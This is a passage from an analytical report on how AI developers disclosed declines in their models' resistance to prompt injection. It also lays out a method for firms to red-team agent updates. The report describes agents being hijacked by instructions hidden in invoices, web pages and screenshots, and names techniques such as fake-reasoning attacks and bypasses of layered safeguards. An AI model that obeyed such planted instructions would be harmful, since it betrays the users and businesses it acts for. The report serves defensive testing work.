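### The dispute over computer use

In computer use, the claim fails whether or not the Opus 4.7 used for comparison has safeguards. With thinking on, the safeguards reduced successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 200 to 143 out of 2,800. Against Opus 4.7, 17 attempts succeeded with safeguards and 13 without. Given 200 attempts per scenario, an attacker hijacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards in eight of 14 scenarios and Opus 4.7 with safeguards in two.

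The results for other models suggest that resistance to hijacking in computer use comes mostly from the model. With thinking on, the attacker hijacked Claude Mythos Preview in three of the 14 scenarios whether safeguards were on or off. Attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in 0.54 per cent of attempts, about a ninth of the rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards. For the earlier Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent, or from 11 scenarios to eight.

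There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's claim. It is about what happens "in practice", and the browser test is the one Anthropic designed to represent its Chrome extension and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. In that test, Opus 4.8 with safeguards did much better than Opus 4.7. The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios. The attacker hijacked the protected Opus 4.8 in eight of them, but one of those hijackings depended on the single lucky attempt described earlier.

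The browser results, however, are weak evidence on whether safeguards close the gap, because Opus 4.8 had already done better than Opus 4.7 in the browser without them. Anthropic also sells a coding agent, and in coding Opus 4.8 remained worse than Opus 4.7.

The small number of scenarios is a better argument. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.046 for eight hijacked scenarios against two, and about 0.10 if we leave out the scenario with the single lucky success. But 142 successful attempts against Opus 4.8 would remain, compared with 17 against Opus 4.7. And if the test has too few scenarios to prove that a gap exists, it can't prove that safeguards have closed the gap either.

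The May figures for Opus 4.8 "with safeguards" in coding and computer use reappear in the July card under "with probes enabled", so these tests apparently covered only the probes and may have left out part of Anthropic's protection. A product that also checked actions, or asked the user before sending an email, would probably stop more attacks, but neither card reports a computer-use test of one.

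For Opus 4.8 with thinking on, probes cut successful attempts by 28 per cent in computer use, compared with 70 per cent in coding. The cause of this difference is unclear, but screenshots may be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues found that a small open model spread a command from an image across its representation of the whole page. This might make the command harder for a probe to detect, though nobody has tested that on Claude.

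### Auto mode in the browser

The July browser test provides the best evidence that safeguards can close a gap between models. Without safeguards and with thinking on, attacks succeeded more than eight times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. Auto mode cut the rate for Opus 5 from 3.70 per cent to zero. Against Opus 4.8, only one of 1,290 attempts succeeded with auto mode on, so the results no longer showed a clear difference between the two models.

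Anthropic attributes the strength of auto mode to its two layers. The probes inspect content coming in and the classifier inspects actions going out, so an attack has to get past both. If each layer missed 10 per cent of attacks and their failures were independent, only 1 per cent would get past both. If both layers missed the same attacks, 10 per cent would still get through. An attack that looked like an ordinary part of the user's task might get past both, and Anthropic hasn't published how often the two fail together.

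The zero rate for Opus 5 also depends on the attacks tried, and even for attacks of the same kind, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent of environments. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode across 72 scenarios. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher then ran a handful of trials with an attack the evaluation hadn't included, and got past auto mode in Claude Code in several of them.

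### Who gets the protection

The Decoder pointed out that the zero holds only with auto mode on, in products such as Claude Cowork. Cowork uses probes even when auto mode is off, so its users never use the model without safeguards. VentureBeat's headline *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* is therefore of limited relevance to them, because the 31.5 per cent is for a configuration that Cowork doesn't offer.

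Many companies instead call a model from their own software through a developer's API (application programming interface). Anthropic says it runs probes by default in "most of our agentic products" and offers auto mode in some, including every product that uses its Chrome connectors. It doesn't promise either to API customers in the pages on prompt injection in its May and July cards. These customers may still get some protection, since Cao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's own computer-use software included a safeguard outside the model.

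For an API customer with no such layer, the relevant results are those without safeguards, where the computer-use decline was fifteenfold with thinking on. The same update could therefore make little difference to someone using Claude in Chrome but make a company's own desktop agent much easier to hijack.

OpenAI was more explicit about which safeguards it passed on to developers. When it offered them Operator's model in March 2025, it included the checks for prompt injections and sensitive sites, along with a starter kit for running the agent in an isolated environment. It described the checks as an early warning, which suggests that developers' own software had to decide how to respond. OpenAI also advised developers to isolate the agent and review its actions regularly.

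OpenAI warned that prompt injections could do more harm through the API than in Operator, because programmers could let the model work directly on a computer's operating system. Operator worked only in a browser, where OpenAI controlled the confirmations, the monitor and watch mode.

Google describes its layers as parts of Gemini's own service, which by default browses and runs code on isolated machines in Google's cloud. It doesn't say which layers a company would get if it built its own agent on a Gemini model.

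## What do developers disclose when resistance falls?

Anthropic published enough detail about Opus 4.8 for readers to work out how its resistance to prompt injection changed on each surface, including a large fall in computer use. OpenAI published a lower score for GPT-5.5 without commenting on it. Google named prompt injection as a risk of its computer-use model but gave no figures. VentureBeat calls the cards published with these models the only evidence buyers have from the developers themselves, so a company considering an update has little else to base its decision on.

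### From Anthropic's tables to its summary

Anthropic describes the decline in resistance in several places in the Opus 4.8 card, but only the tables show how large it was in computer use. With safeguards and thinking on, 5.11 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.61 per cent against Opus 4.7. Below the table with these figures, Anthropic calls the result a "middle ground" between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. It then compares only Opus 4.8's results with and without safeguards.

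| Part of the card | How Anthropic describes the change from Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7's rates in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Coding | "A slight regression" with safeguards on | No, only in the table |
| Computer use | "A similar middle ground" | No, only in the table |
| Opening of the pages on prompt injection | Between the two older models, but safeguards bring it "in line with Opus 4.7" | No |
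| Executive summary | "Somewhat less robust", but safeguards close the gap "in practice" | No |

In its pages on prompt injection, Anthropic uses the word "regression" only for coding, where the attack success rate per attempt, with safeguards and thinking on, was almost five times Opus 4.7's. The same rate for computer use was more than eight times Opus 4.7's.

The executive summary states plainly that the new model is less robust than the old one, and it gives prompt injection as the example. It contains no figures for the decline, but Anthropic gives no numerical test results, good or bad, anywhere in the summary. The more serious omission is computer use, where the decline was largest and most of it remained even with safeguards.

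The summary also lists "refusing malicious requests" as an area where Opus 4.8 improved. It did improve in coding, but in computer use it refused harmful requests less often than Opus 4.7. The summary therefore leaves out that the new model got worse in computer use at both resisting prompt injection and refusing users' harmful requests.

Even a close reader can miss the computer-use result. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published and credited Anthropic with disclosing its regression explicitly, with numbers. Yet its article gives Opus 4.8's attack success rates for coding and browser use but not for computer use. VentureBeat may have left those out because the browser figures were higher and made a more striking story, not because of Anthropic's wording.

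### GPT-5.5's lower score

OpenAI tests its models with known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services such as an email account. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives a robustness score for each of four models, where higher is better. OpenAI doesn't define the score, but it is probably the share of attacks the model resisted. If so, the failure rate is one minus the score.

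| Model | Score | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | 3.7% |

The score fell from 0.998 to 0.963, so the failure rate rose from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent, more than eighteenfold. GPT-5.5 also scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2, two versions earlier in the table.

OpenAI disclosed the fall by printing the old and new scores side by side, but wrote nothing about it. The whole entry is two sentences describing the test, followed by the scores.

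OpenAI discusses lower scores elsewhere in the card. It says that most of the declines in its tests of harmful content are not statistically significant, and it traced a low score on hateful content to requests to translate such text, which its policies allow. But it doesn't comment on the decline in resistance to prompt injection, or on GPT-5.5 being slightly less likely than GPT-5.4 to ask for confirmation before sending an important message (0.98 against 1.00).

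Chance probably doesn't explain the fall in the connector score. OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks it used, but if each trial counts as a pass or a failure, GPT-5.4's score of 0.998 requires at least 400 trials. The model must have failed at least once, and one failure in fewer than 400 trials would round to 0.997 or lower. With 400 trials per model, GPT-5.4 would have failed once and GPT-5.5 about 15 times. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below 0.001 for that difference.

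Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation if the trials were independent. It is more plausible if OpenAI repeated a few attacks many times, because one new weakness could then cause most of the failures.

In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi called the fall a regression and OpenAI's analysis inadequate. He also argued that 99.8 per cent was far too high for a realistic test. If he is right, GPT-5.4's score overstated its resistance, and GPT-5.5's probably does too. The fall would still matter, because the model got worse at resisting known attacks, which are the easiest to defend against.

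The connector test also provides little evidence about computer use. In 2025, OpenAI published an attack success rate for its browser agent Operator and repeated the test when it changed the underlying model. The GPT-5.5 card has no equivalent. Its only safety results for computer use measure how often the model asks the user for confirmation.

### How the fall disappeared

Two months later, GPT-5.5's connector score had risen to 1.000. The new figure appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) in June and again in the full card in July. These later tables list scores of 0.649, 0.971, 0.998 and 1.000 for successive models, so someone who sees only them would not know that resistance had ever fallen.

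The only explanation is a general note that comparison values come from recent snapshots of older models and "may vary slightly" from earlier cards. But the score rose from 0.963 to 1.000, which means the failure rate fell from 3.7 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in a later version of GPT-5.5, which would be good news for customers, or it may have changed the test or the scoring, which would mean the April figure was misleading.

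OpenAI doesn't seem to revise old scores only in its own favour. In simulated conversations about mental health, GPT-5.5 scored 0.981 in the April card but 0.820 in the July one. Both revisions are large, and readers have only the general note to explain them.

A harder test could have shown whether GPT-5.5 really was weaker than GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added stronger versions of the company's attacks, aimed at web search and at functions supplied by programmers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. GPT-5.5 has a dash instead of a score, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

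The drop in resistance is hard to see in Anthropic's next Opus card too, because its tables leave out Opus 4.7. But Anthropic didn't change any old figures, so readers could still find the missing comparison in the May card.

### Results that came after the release

On 3 August, 25 days after GPT-5.6 became generally available, OpenAI added new prompt injection results to the model's card. The results came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trains to attack other models. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that GPT-Red trains alongside the models it attacks. It earns a reward when an attack works, and those models earn one when they resist the attack and finish their original task. As they get better at resisting, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

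OpenAI had reported that this attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84 per cent of one set of scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers. Testing with GPT-Red is therefore much more demanding than replaying known attacks through connectors.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for how often GPT-Red's attacks succeeded. About 0.05 per cent of attacks succeeded when GPT-Red wrote to GPT-5.6 Sol directly, as a user would. When GPT-Red planted instructions in material that an agent read, the success rates were 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna.

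At launch, Sol had a perfect score on the connector test, but the launch card gave it 0.910 on the harder search and function-calling test, which implies a failure rate of 9 per cent. OpenAI therefore hadn't concealed the problem that the new figures showed, though customers who looked only at the connector test would have missed it. Customers did not, however, have a result against an attacker that looks for new weaknesses.

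OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the GPT-Red results may overstate how well the model resists attackers it wasn't trained against. OpenAI also reports an average over scenarios similar to those in Gray Swan's public competition, which covered tool use, coding and computer use. An average can't show whether the model is much weaker in one of these areas than in the others.

The choice of test also affects which model looks safest. Luna had the lowest attack success rate of the three against GPT-Red, but the highest when Anthropic ran the 28-scenario benchmark. A customer who had only one of these results could choose the wrong model.

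Three days after adding the GPT-Red results, OpenAI updated the models in ChatGPT. The new version of Sol kept its name, while the July version stayed in use in the company's coding agent, Codex, and in ChatGPT Work. "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore referred to two versions at once.

The card for that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), contains much less about prompt injection. The August version of Sol scored 1.000 on connectors, but the card gives no results from GPT-Red or from the harder search and function-calling test, even though it describes that test. OpenAI says that the new Luna performs as well as earlier models but gives no score for it. The comparison also omits the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which ChatGPT had been using and which is the main baseline elsewhere in the card.

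By September, OpenAI had improved its reporting in some respects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replaced the connector and search tests with GPT-Red because recent models did too well on them. The share of planted attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so failures fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. The earlier figure matches the one OpenAI published for Sol in August, so those late results now serve as a baseline. OpenAI also commissioned a separate test from Gray Swan.

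The Astra card has a dated change log as well. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected the results of a medical test and explained that it had set the test up wrongly. Customers would have known whether the model or the test had changed if OpenAI had published a similar entry for GPT-5.5's connector score.

OpenAI has also reported a decline openly. Near the start of the Astra card, it says that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect from the model's written reasoning. It then explains the evidence and its limits over several paragraphs. OpenAI gave no such explanation for GPT-5.5's fall in resistance to prompt injection.

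### Google and Meta

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (October 2025) covers an agent that works through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. It lists instructions hidden in websites as a risk and describes protections, such as asking the user to confirm purchases, but it gives no attack success rate with or without those protections.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro further to operate graphical interfaces. In the model card for the new version, Google refers readers to the original model's evaluations for safety results, but those results can't show whether the further training changed the model's resistance to planted instructions. Google also writes that results from some internal safety tests appear "below", but only descriptions of risks and protections follow.

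Google did publish benchmark results comparing the model with Anthropic's and OpenAI's on web and phone tasks, and it usually came first. A buyer could therefore see that the new agent was good at using websites, but not how often a website could hijack it. Outsiders later supplied some evidence on hijacking. In Gray Swan's competition, 16.2 per cent of computer-use attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model on which the agent was built.

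Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to prompt injection but gave no number, according to VentureBeat. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test of Gemini 3.8 Flash that produced figures, but without the same test on its predecessor, those figures can't show whether an update improved resistance.

Meta's published results for its Llama models are about protections added around the models. VentureBeat reports that two of these protections, a classifier that looks for injections and a program that checks whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent. These figures help a buyer who plans to install the protections, but they don't show whether one version of Llama is easier to hijack than the last.

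The table compares these disclosures on five points.

| Disclosure | Surfaces with results | Figures | Compared with the previous version? | With and without safeguards? | Is a decline called one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser use | Attack success rates | Yes | Yes, except for tool use | Yes, for coding and in general terms in the summary |
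| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors | One score per model | Yes | Not stated | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July, with August additions) | Connectors, search and function calling, mixed agent scenarios | Scores and attack success rates | At launch, only for connectors | Not stated | No decline reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Mixed agent scenarios | Share of attacks resisted | Yes | Not stated | No decline reported |
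| Google, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | None | None | No | No | No results to judge |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None | Only a claim of stronger resistance | Without figures | No | No results to judge |
| Meta, protections for Llama | Tool use | Attack success rates | No | Yes | No results to judge |

### What the companies' own policies cover

All three companies that publish model or system cards also have policies on severe risks from advanced AI. None of these policies, as the companies applied them in these cards, required them to report that a new version was easier to hijack.

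Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has analysed publicly. For Opus 4.8, it considered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the danger of a misaligned model with access to sensitive systems. A model that became easier to hijack without becoming more capable wouldn't meet that condition. Anthropic says it publishes a system card with every major release, but the policy, as the Opus 4.8 card describes it, doesn't specify which prompt injection results a system card must include.

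OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also concerns dangerous capabilities. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI applies it to biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and reports prompt injection separately. Google decided that its computer-use model didn't need an assessment under its Frontier Safety Framework because the model could only operate browser and mobile interfaces. The model would encounter hidden instructions through those same interfaces.

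### Should developers publish a bad result?

Buyers need these figures because an update can help one part of their business and harm another. A firm might use one agent to write software and another to process invoices on a desktop. The tables show that successful attacks on the desktop agent could become eight times as common, even with the safeguards Anthropic tested. If the firm relied on the Opus 4.8 summary, it would expect safeguards to cancel out any loss of resistance. With the tables, it might still want the new model for its other strengths, but it would know that the desktop agent was the one at greater risk.

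One argument for publishing less is that detailed results could also help attackers. Anthropic's tables show which surface is weakest and whether attacks work better with thinking on or off. An attacker with limited time could use them to choose a target. Fixing the weakness can also be slow because it may require retraining the model, and customers waited about two months for Opus 5.

This is a reason to keep the wording of attacks secret, but a weaker reason to withhold success rates. Anyone with access to a public model can test which attacks work on it, and a rate of 7 per cent doesn't tell them what to write. The name of a successful technique is more useful to an attacker, and OpenAI has published one. TechRepublic reports that attacks using fake reasoning succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed the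 technique after training a newer model to resist it, which limits the harm, although anyone still using GPT-5.1 remained exposed.

The risk to a developer's reputation is easier to demonstrate. VentureBeat put Opus 4.8's browser result of 31.5 per cent in its headline, although that was better than Opus 4.7's 40.0 per cent. GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 looks almost perfect but was worse than its predecessor's. The two tests were very different, because Anthropic's red-teamers developed new attacks for the browser, while OpenAI used attacks it already knew.

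When Anthropic ran the 28-scenario benchmark on both models, the order was reversed. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8 may well have been the more resistant model despite the alarming headline from its developer.

If readers compare numbers from different tests, developers have a reason to choose easy tests or publish nothing. VentureBeat blames the lack of an industry standard and argues that buyers should treat any surface without a published rate as untested. Developers would then gain less by publishing nothing. A shared benchmark would also help, if someone replaced its attacks before models learned to resist them.

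Neither argument for restraint justifies being vague about figures that are already public. Anthropic could have named computer use in its summary without telling attackers anything new, because the same document gave the rates. OpenAI could have stated in the GPT-5.5 card that more known attacks succeeded against that model than against GPT-5.4.

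## How can a regression be caught before an agent changes model?

A company can catch a regression by testing the old and new models side by side in its own software before it switches. The developer's published results can't replace this test, because they come from the developer's own scenarios and safeguards. A developer can run the same comparison earlier, on snapshots of the new model, while there is still time to change the training or hold back the release.

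Suppose a firm has an agent that reads emailed invoices and enters them in a desktop accounting program. Before updating the model, the firm wants to know whether the update would make the agent more likely to pay a fraudster because of an instruction hidden in an invoice.

### Running both versions on the same work

The firm first has to identify the two versions it is comparing. A product name may not be enough, since "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two versions at once in August 2026. Developers also offer names for fixed versions, such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514, which ends in a date. The firm should test both versions before the developer retires the old one.

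The firm could then proceed as follows:

1. Copy the agent's working environment and fill it with dummy accounts and files, so that a successful attack does no harm.
2. Write scenarios that each pair an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, and plant the instruction wherever a stranger's text could reach the agent.
3. Give both versions the same tasks, standing instructions, permissions, screen size and limit on steps.
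4. Test with the safeguards the firm really uses and, if possible, without any.
5. Test with thinking on and off, or only in the mode the firm uses if it never changes it.
6. Report each surface separately, with the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios with at least one success.
7. Repeat the tasks with harmless instructions in place of the planted ones, and count completed tasks and false positives.

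The last step compares how often the old and new models interrupt legitimate work. Each ordinary task needs more than one run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran each task five times on 15 models and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently.

A test can't always change the model and keep everything else the same. In documentation from 2025, Anthropic listed different versions of its computer-use tool for Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, and the later version added actions such as scrolling and dragging. A firm moving between those models would have been testing the model and the tool together. That comparison is right for deciding whether to switch, but it can't show that the model's weights caused a decline in resistance to prompt injection.

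A firm may also be unable to test the model without safeguards. The same documentation says that Anthropic automatically ran classifiers for customers who used the tool. When a classifier flagged a possible injection in a screenshot, it steered the model to ask the user for confirmation. Customers could ask Anthropic to turn this off, for example if nobody was there to answer. A firm that has done so should test with the classifiers off, because they would make its agent look safer than it is.

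The firm should also record results separately for each of the attacker's goals. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes tests of five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between goals. Suppose an update cuts the rate for harmless emails from 20 to 5 per cent but raises the rate for malicious programs from 1 to 6 per cent. The new model is more dangerous, even though the average of the two rates falls from 10.5 to 5.5 per cent.

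### Why two sets of attacks are needed

Running a fixed set of attacks on each model version shows whether known methods work more often on the new one, and lets the firm compare this update with earlier ones. The set should include attacks that worked on robust models because, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, these are particularly likely to transfer to weaker ones.

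The second set has to be developed against the new model, because a fixed set can miss weaknesses that the update created. In a 2025 CAISI experiment, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version did. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against the upgraded model on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest old attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time and the strongest new one 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking environments that they weren't designed for.

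The rise from 11 to 81 per cent came from a change in the attack, not the model, so it wasn't a regression. Comparing two models on fresh attacks developed only against the new one also puts the new one at a disadvantage. A fairer method is to give red-teamers equal time with each version and compare how well each resists the attacks made for it. By this method, Anthropic's browser results show only a small improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, whereas the old attacks had suggested a much larger one.

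Writing a fresh set of attacks for each model doubles the cost of red teaming. A firm that can afford only one fresh set should use it on the new model to measure how exposed the firm would be after switching. It can then add the attacks that work to the fixed set for the next update.

The fresh attacks should also vary in method and in where the agent encounters them. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of the attack tool ASPIRE in which a search that stuck to proven methods succeeded more often than one that kept exploring (45.5 against 40.0 per cent), but found 24 distinct weaknesses rather than 81. They also report Anthropic's finding that training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early snapshots more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pasted in. A test that covered only tool results would have shown an improvement and missed this regression.

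Some of the necessary software is free. CAISI published its additions to the AgentDojo benchmark, and Damianakis and Psounis published their automated attacker. Both were built for agents that call tools, so a firm with a desktop agent would still have to write its own graphical scenarios.

### How many scenarios are enough?

Suppose the old model obeys 0.5 per cent of planted instructions and the new one 5 per cent. The firm wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, known as the test's power, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if the two models are equally resistant. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of independent attempts needed per version is roughly

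n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 and 0.84 are points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the chosen false-alarm risk and power. For these rates,

n = 7.84 × 0.0525 / 0.002025 ≈ 203.

With 200 attempts per version, the firm should expect about one success against the old model and ten against the new one. The formula slightly overstates the power for such small counts, and with Fisher's exact test, 200 attempts per version give a power of about 76 per cent. Detecting a smaller rise, such as from 0.5 to 1 per cent, would need about 4,700 attempts per version.

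All of this assumes independent attempts, and attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if attempts at the same scenario are no more alike than attempts at different ones, and 1 if every attempt at a scenario has the same outcome. If there are S scenarios with m attempts at each, they are worth

S × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

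independent attempts. However large m becomes, this never exceeds S/ρ. The table shows what the firm would need to match 200 independent attempts if ρ were 0.2, a value chosen for illustration.

| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios needed | Total attempts per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 72 | 360 |
| 10 | 56 | 560 |
| 200 | 41 | 8,200 |

With only 14 scenarios, the firm could never get the equivalent of more than 70 independent attempts, however many times it repeated each one. Raising the number of attempts per scenario from 10 to 200 would let the firm write 15 fewer scenarios but would add more than 7,600 runs. About five attempts at each of 72 scenarios would be a sensible plan. With two versions and two sets of attacks, that comes to 1,440 runs for one surface in one configuration.

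The true value of ρ can be very different. For Opus 4.8 in computer use with thinking on, Anthropic's totals imply a ρ of about 0.08 if the 200 successes were spread evenly over the seven hijacked scenarios, and about 0.94 if nearly all of them came from one. The 2,800 attempts therefore provided about as much information as 15 to 170 independent ones. These figures somewhat understate the information available for comparing versions, because both versions face the same scenarios and a paired analysis can remove some of the differences in difficulty.

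Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on what the firm wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which announced a February 2026 report on question-and-answer benchmarks, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of items from its performance on the wider population of similar items. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly on the wider population. More attempts at the same scenarios give the firm a more precise measure of how a model handles them, but the firm needs more scenarios to estimate how the model would handle next month's invoices.

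A small firm can still detect a large regression. If attackers hijack the old model in none of 20 scenarios and the new one in five, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.047. The firm should choose the deciding comparison before testing, because each extra comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing four surfaces with thinking on and off makes eight comparisons. If they were independent and each used a 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34 per cent (1 − 0.95⁸).

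### Gaps in the official guidance

CAISI's experiment with the British institute is the most useful official source for this kind of test. CAISI recommends using new attacks, reporting results for each goal and repeating attempts, but it doesn't give a procedure for comparing two versions of a model.

More general guidance contains less about hijacking. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft on automated benchmarks, intended for companies that develop or deploy AI. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the centre expected to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red teaming and tests of agents. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including that of Rabanser and colleagues, who did not test attacks.

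The US government's newest guidance on agents excludes hijacking. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, covers agents that take significant "uninstructed" actions. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so an agent that obeyed a planted instruction would fall outside it, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out. Some of the guidance's controls would still limit the damage, such as giving an agent as few privileges as possible and restricting which network addresses it can reach.

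### What to do if the new model does worse

The firm can delay the update, but it then goes without whatever the new model does better. That may include other kinds of safety. Opus 4.8, for example, took fewer unrequested actions than any earlier Claude model. Opus 5 arrived about two months after Opus 4.8 and reversed the decline in resistance to prompt injection during computer use, but nobody could have counted on that in May. The firm also can't delay forever, because developers eventually retire old models.

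The firm can keep the old model for exposed tasks, such as reading invoices from strangers, and use the new one for internal work, rather than hold back the whole update. It would then have two models to maintain and test. Someone would also have to sort the tasks correctly, which can be difficult because an internal report can contain text copied from an outside email.

Narrower permissions protect the firm whichever model it uses. Anthropic advised developers to keep login details and other sensitive data away from the model and to limit its internet access to an approved list of sites. The firm could let the invoice agent prepare payments but not release them, or pay only suppliers already on file. Employees would then have to do the remaining steps and keep the lists up to date. An approved site can still carry a malicious advertisement or review, so the list of sites reduces exposure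 but does not remove it.

Anthropic also recommended running the agent on a separate virtual machine with few privileges. This keeps a hijacked agent away from the rest of an employee's computer, but someone has to set up the machine and move files in and out. It doesn't protect accounts that are signed in on the virtual machine, so a hijacked agent can still use an accounting program that is open there.

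Confirming an agent's actions takes a person's time and attention. If the firm handles 200 invoices a day and each check takes a minute, someone spends more than three hours a day approving them. People also miss attacks, as the testers of Anthropic's coding agent did. The firm would do better to require confirmation only for a few serious actions, such as paying a new account, and to show the request in a window that the agent can't operate.

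The best first step for the invoice agent is probably to remove its power to release payments, because that protection would hold even if the test had missed a weakness. Whether to also update the model should depend on a limit set before the results are known. Rabanser and colleagues suggest such minimum thresholds for moving an agent from an isolated trial into real use, with stricter requirements for agents that work without supervision. They also recommend repeating tests at regular intervals. For prompt injection, this makes sense even when the model stays the same, since the developer may change the safeguards around it and attackers will find new methods.
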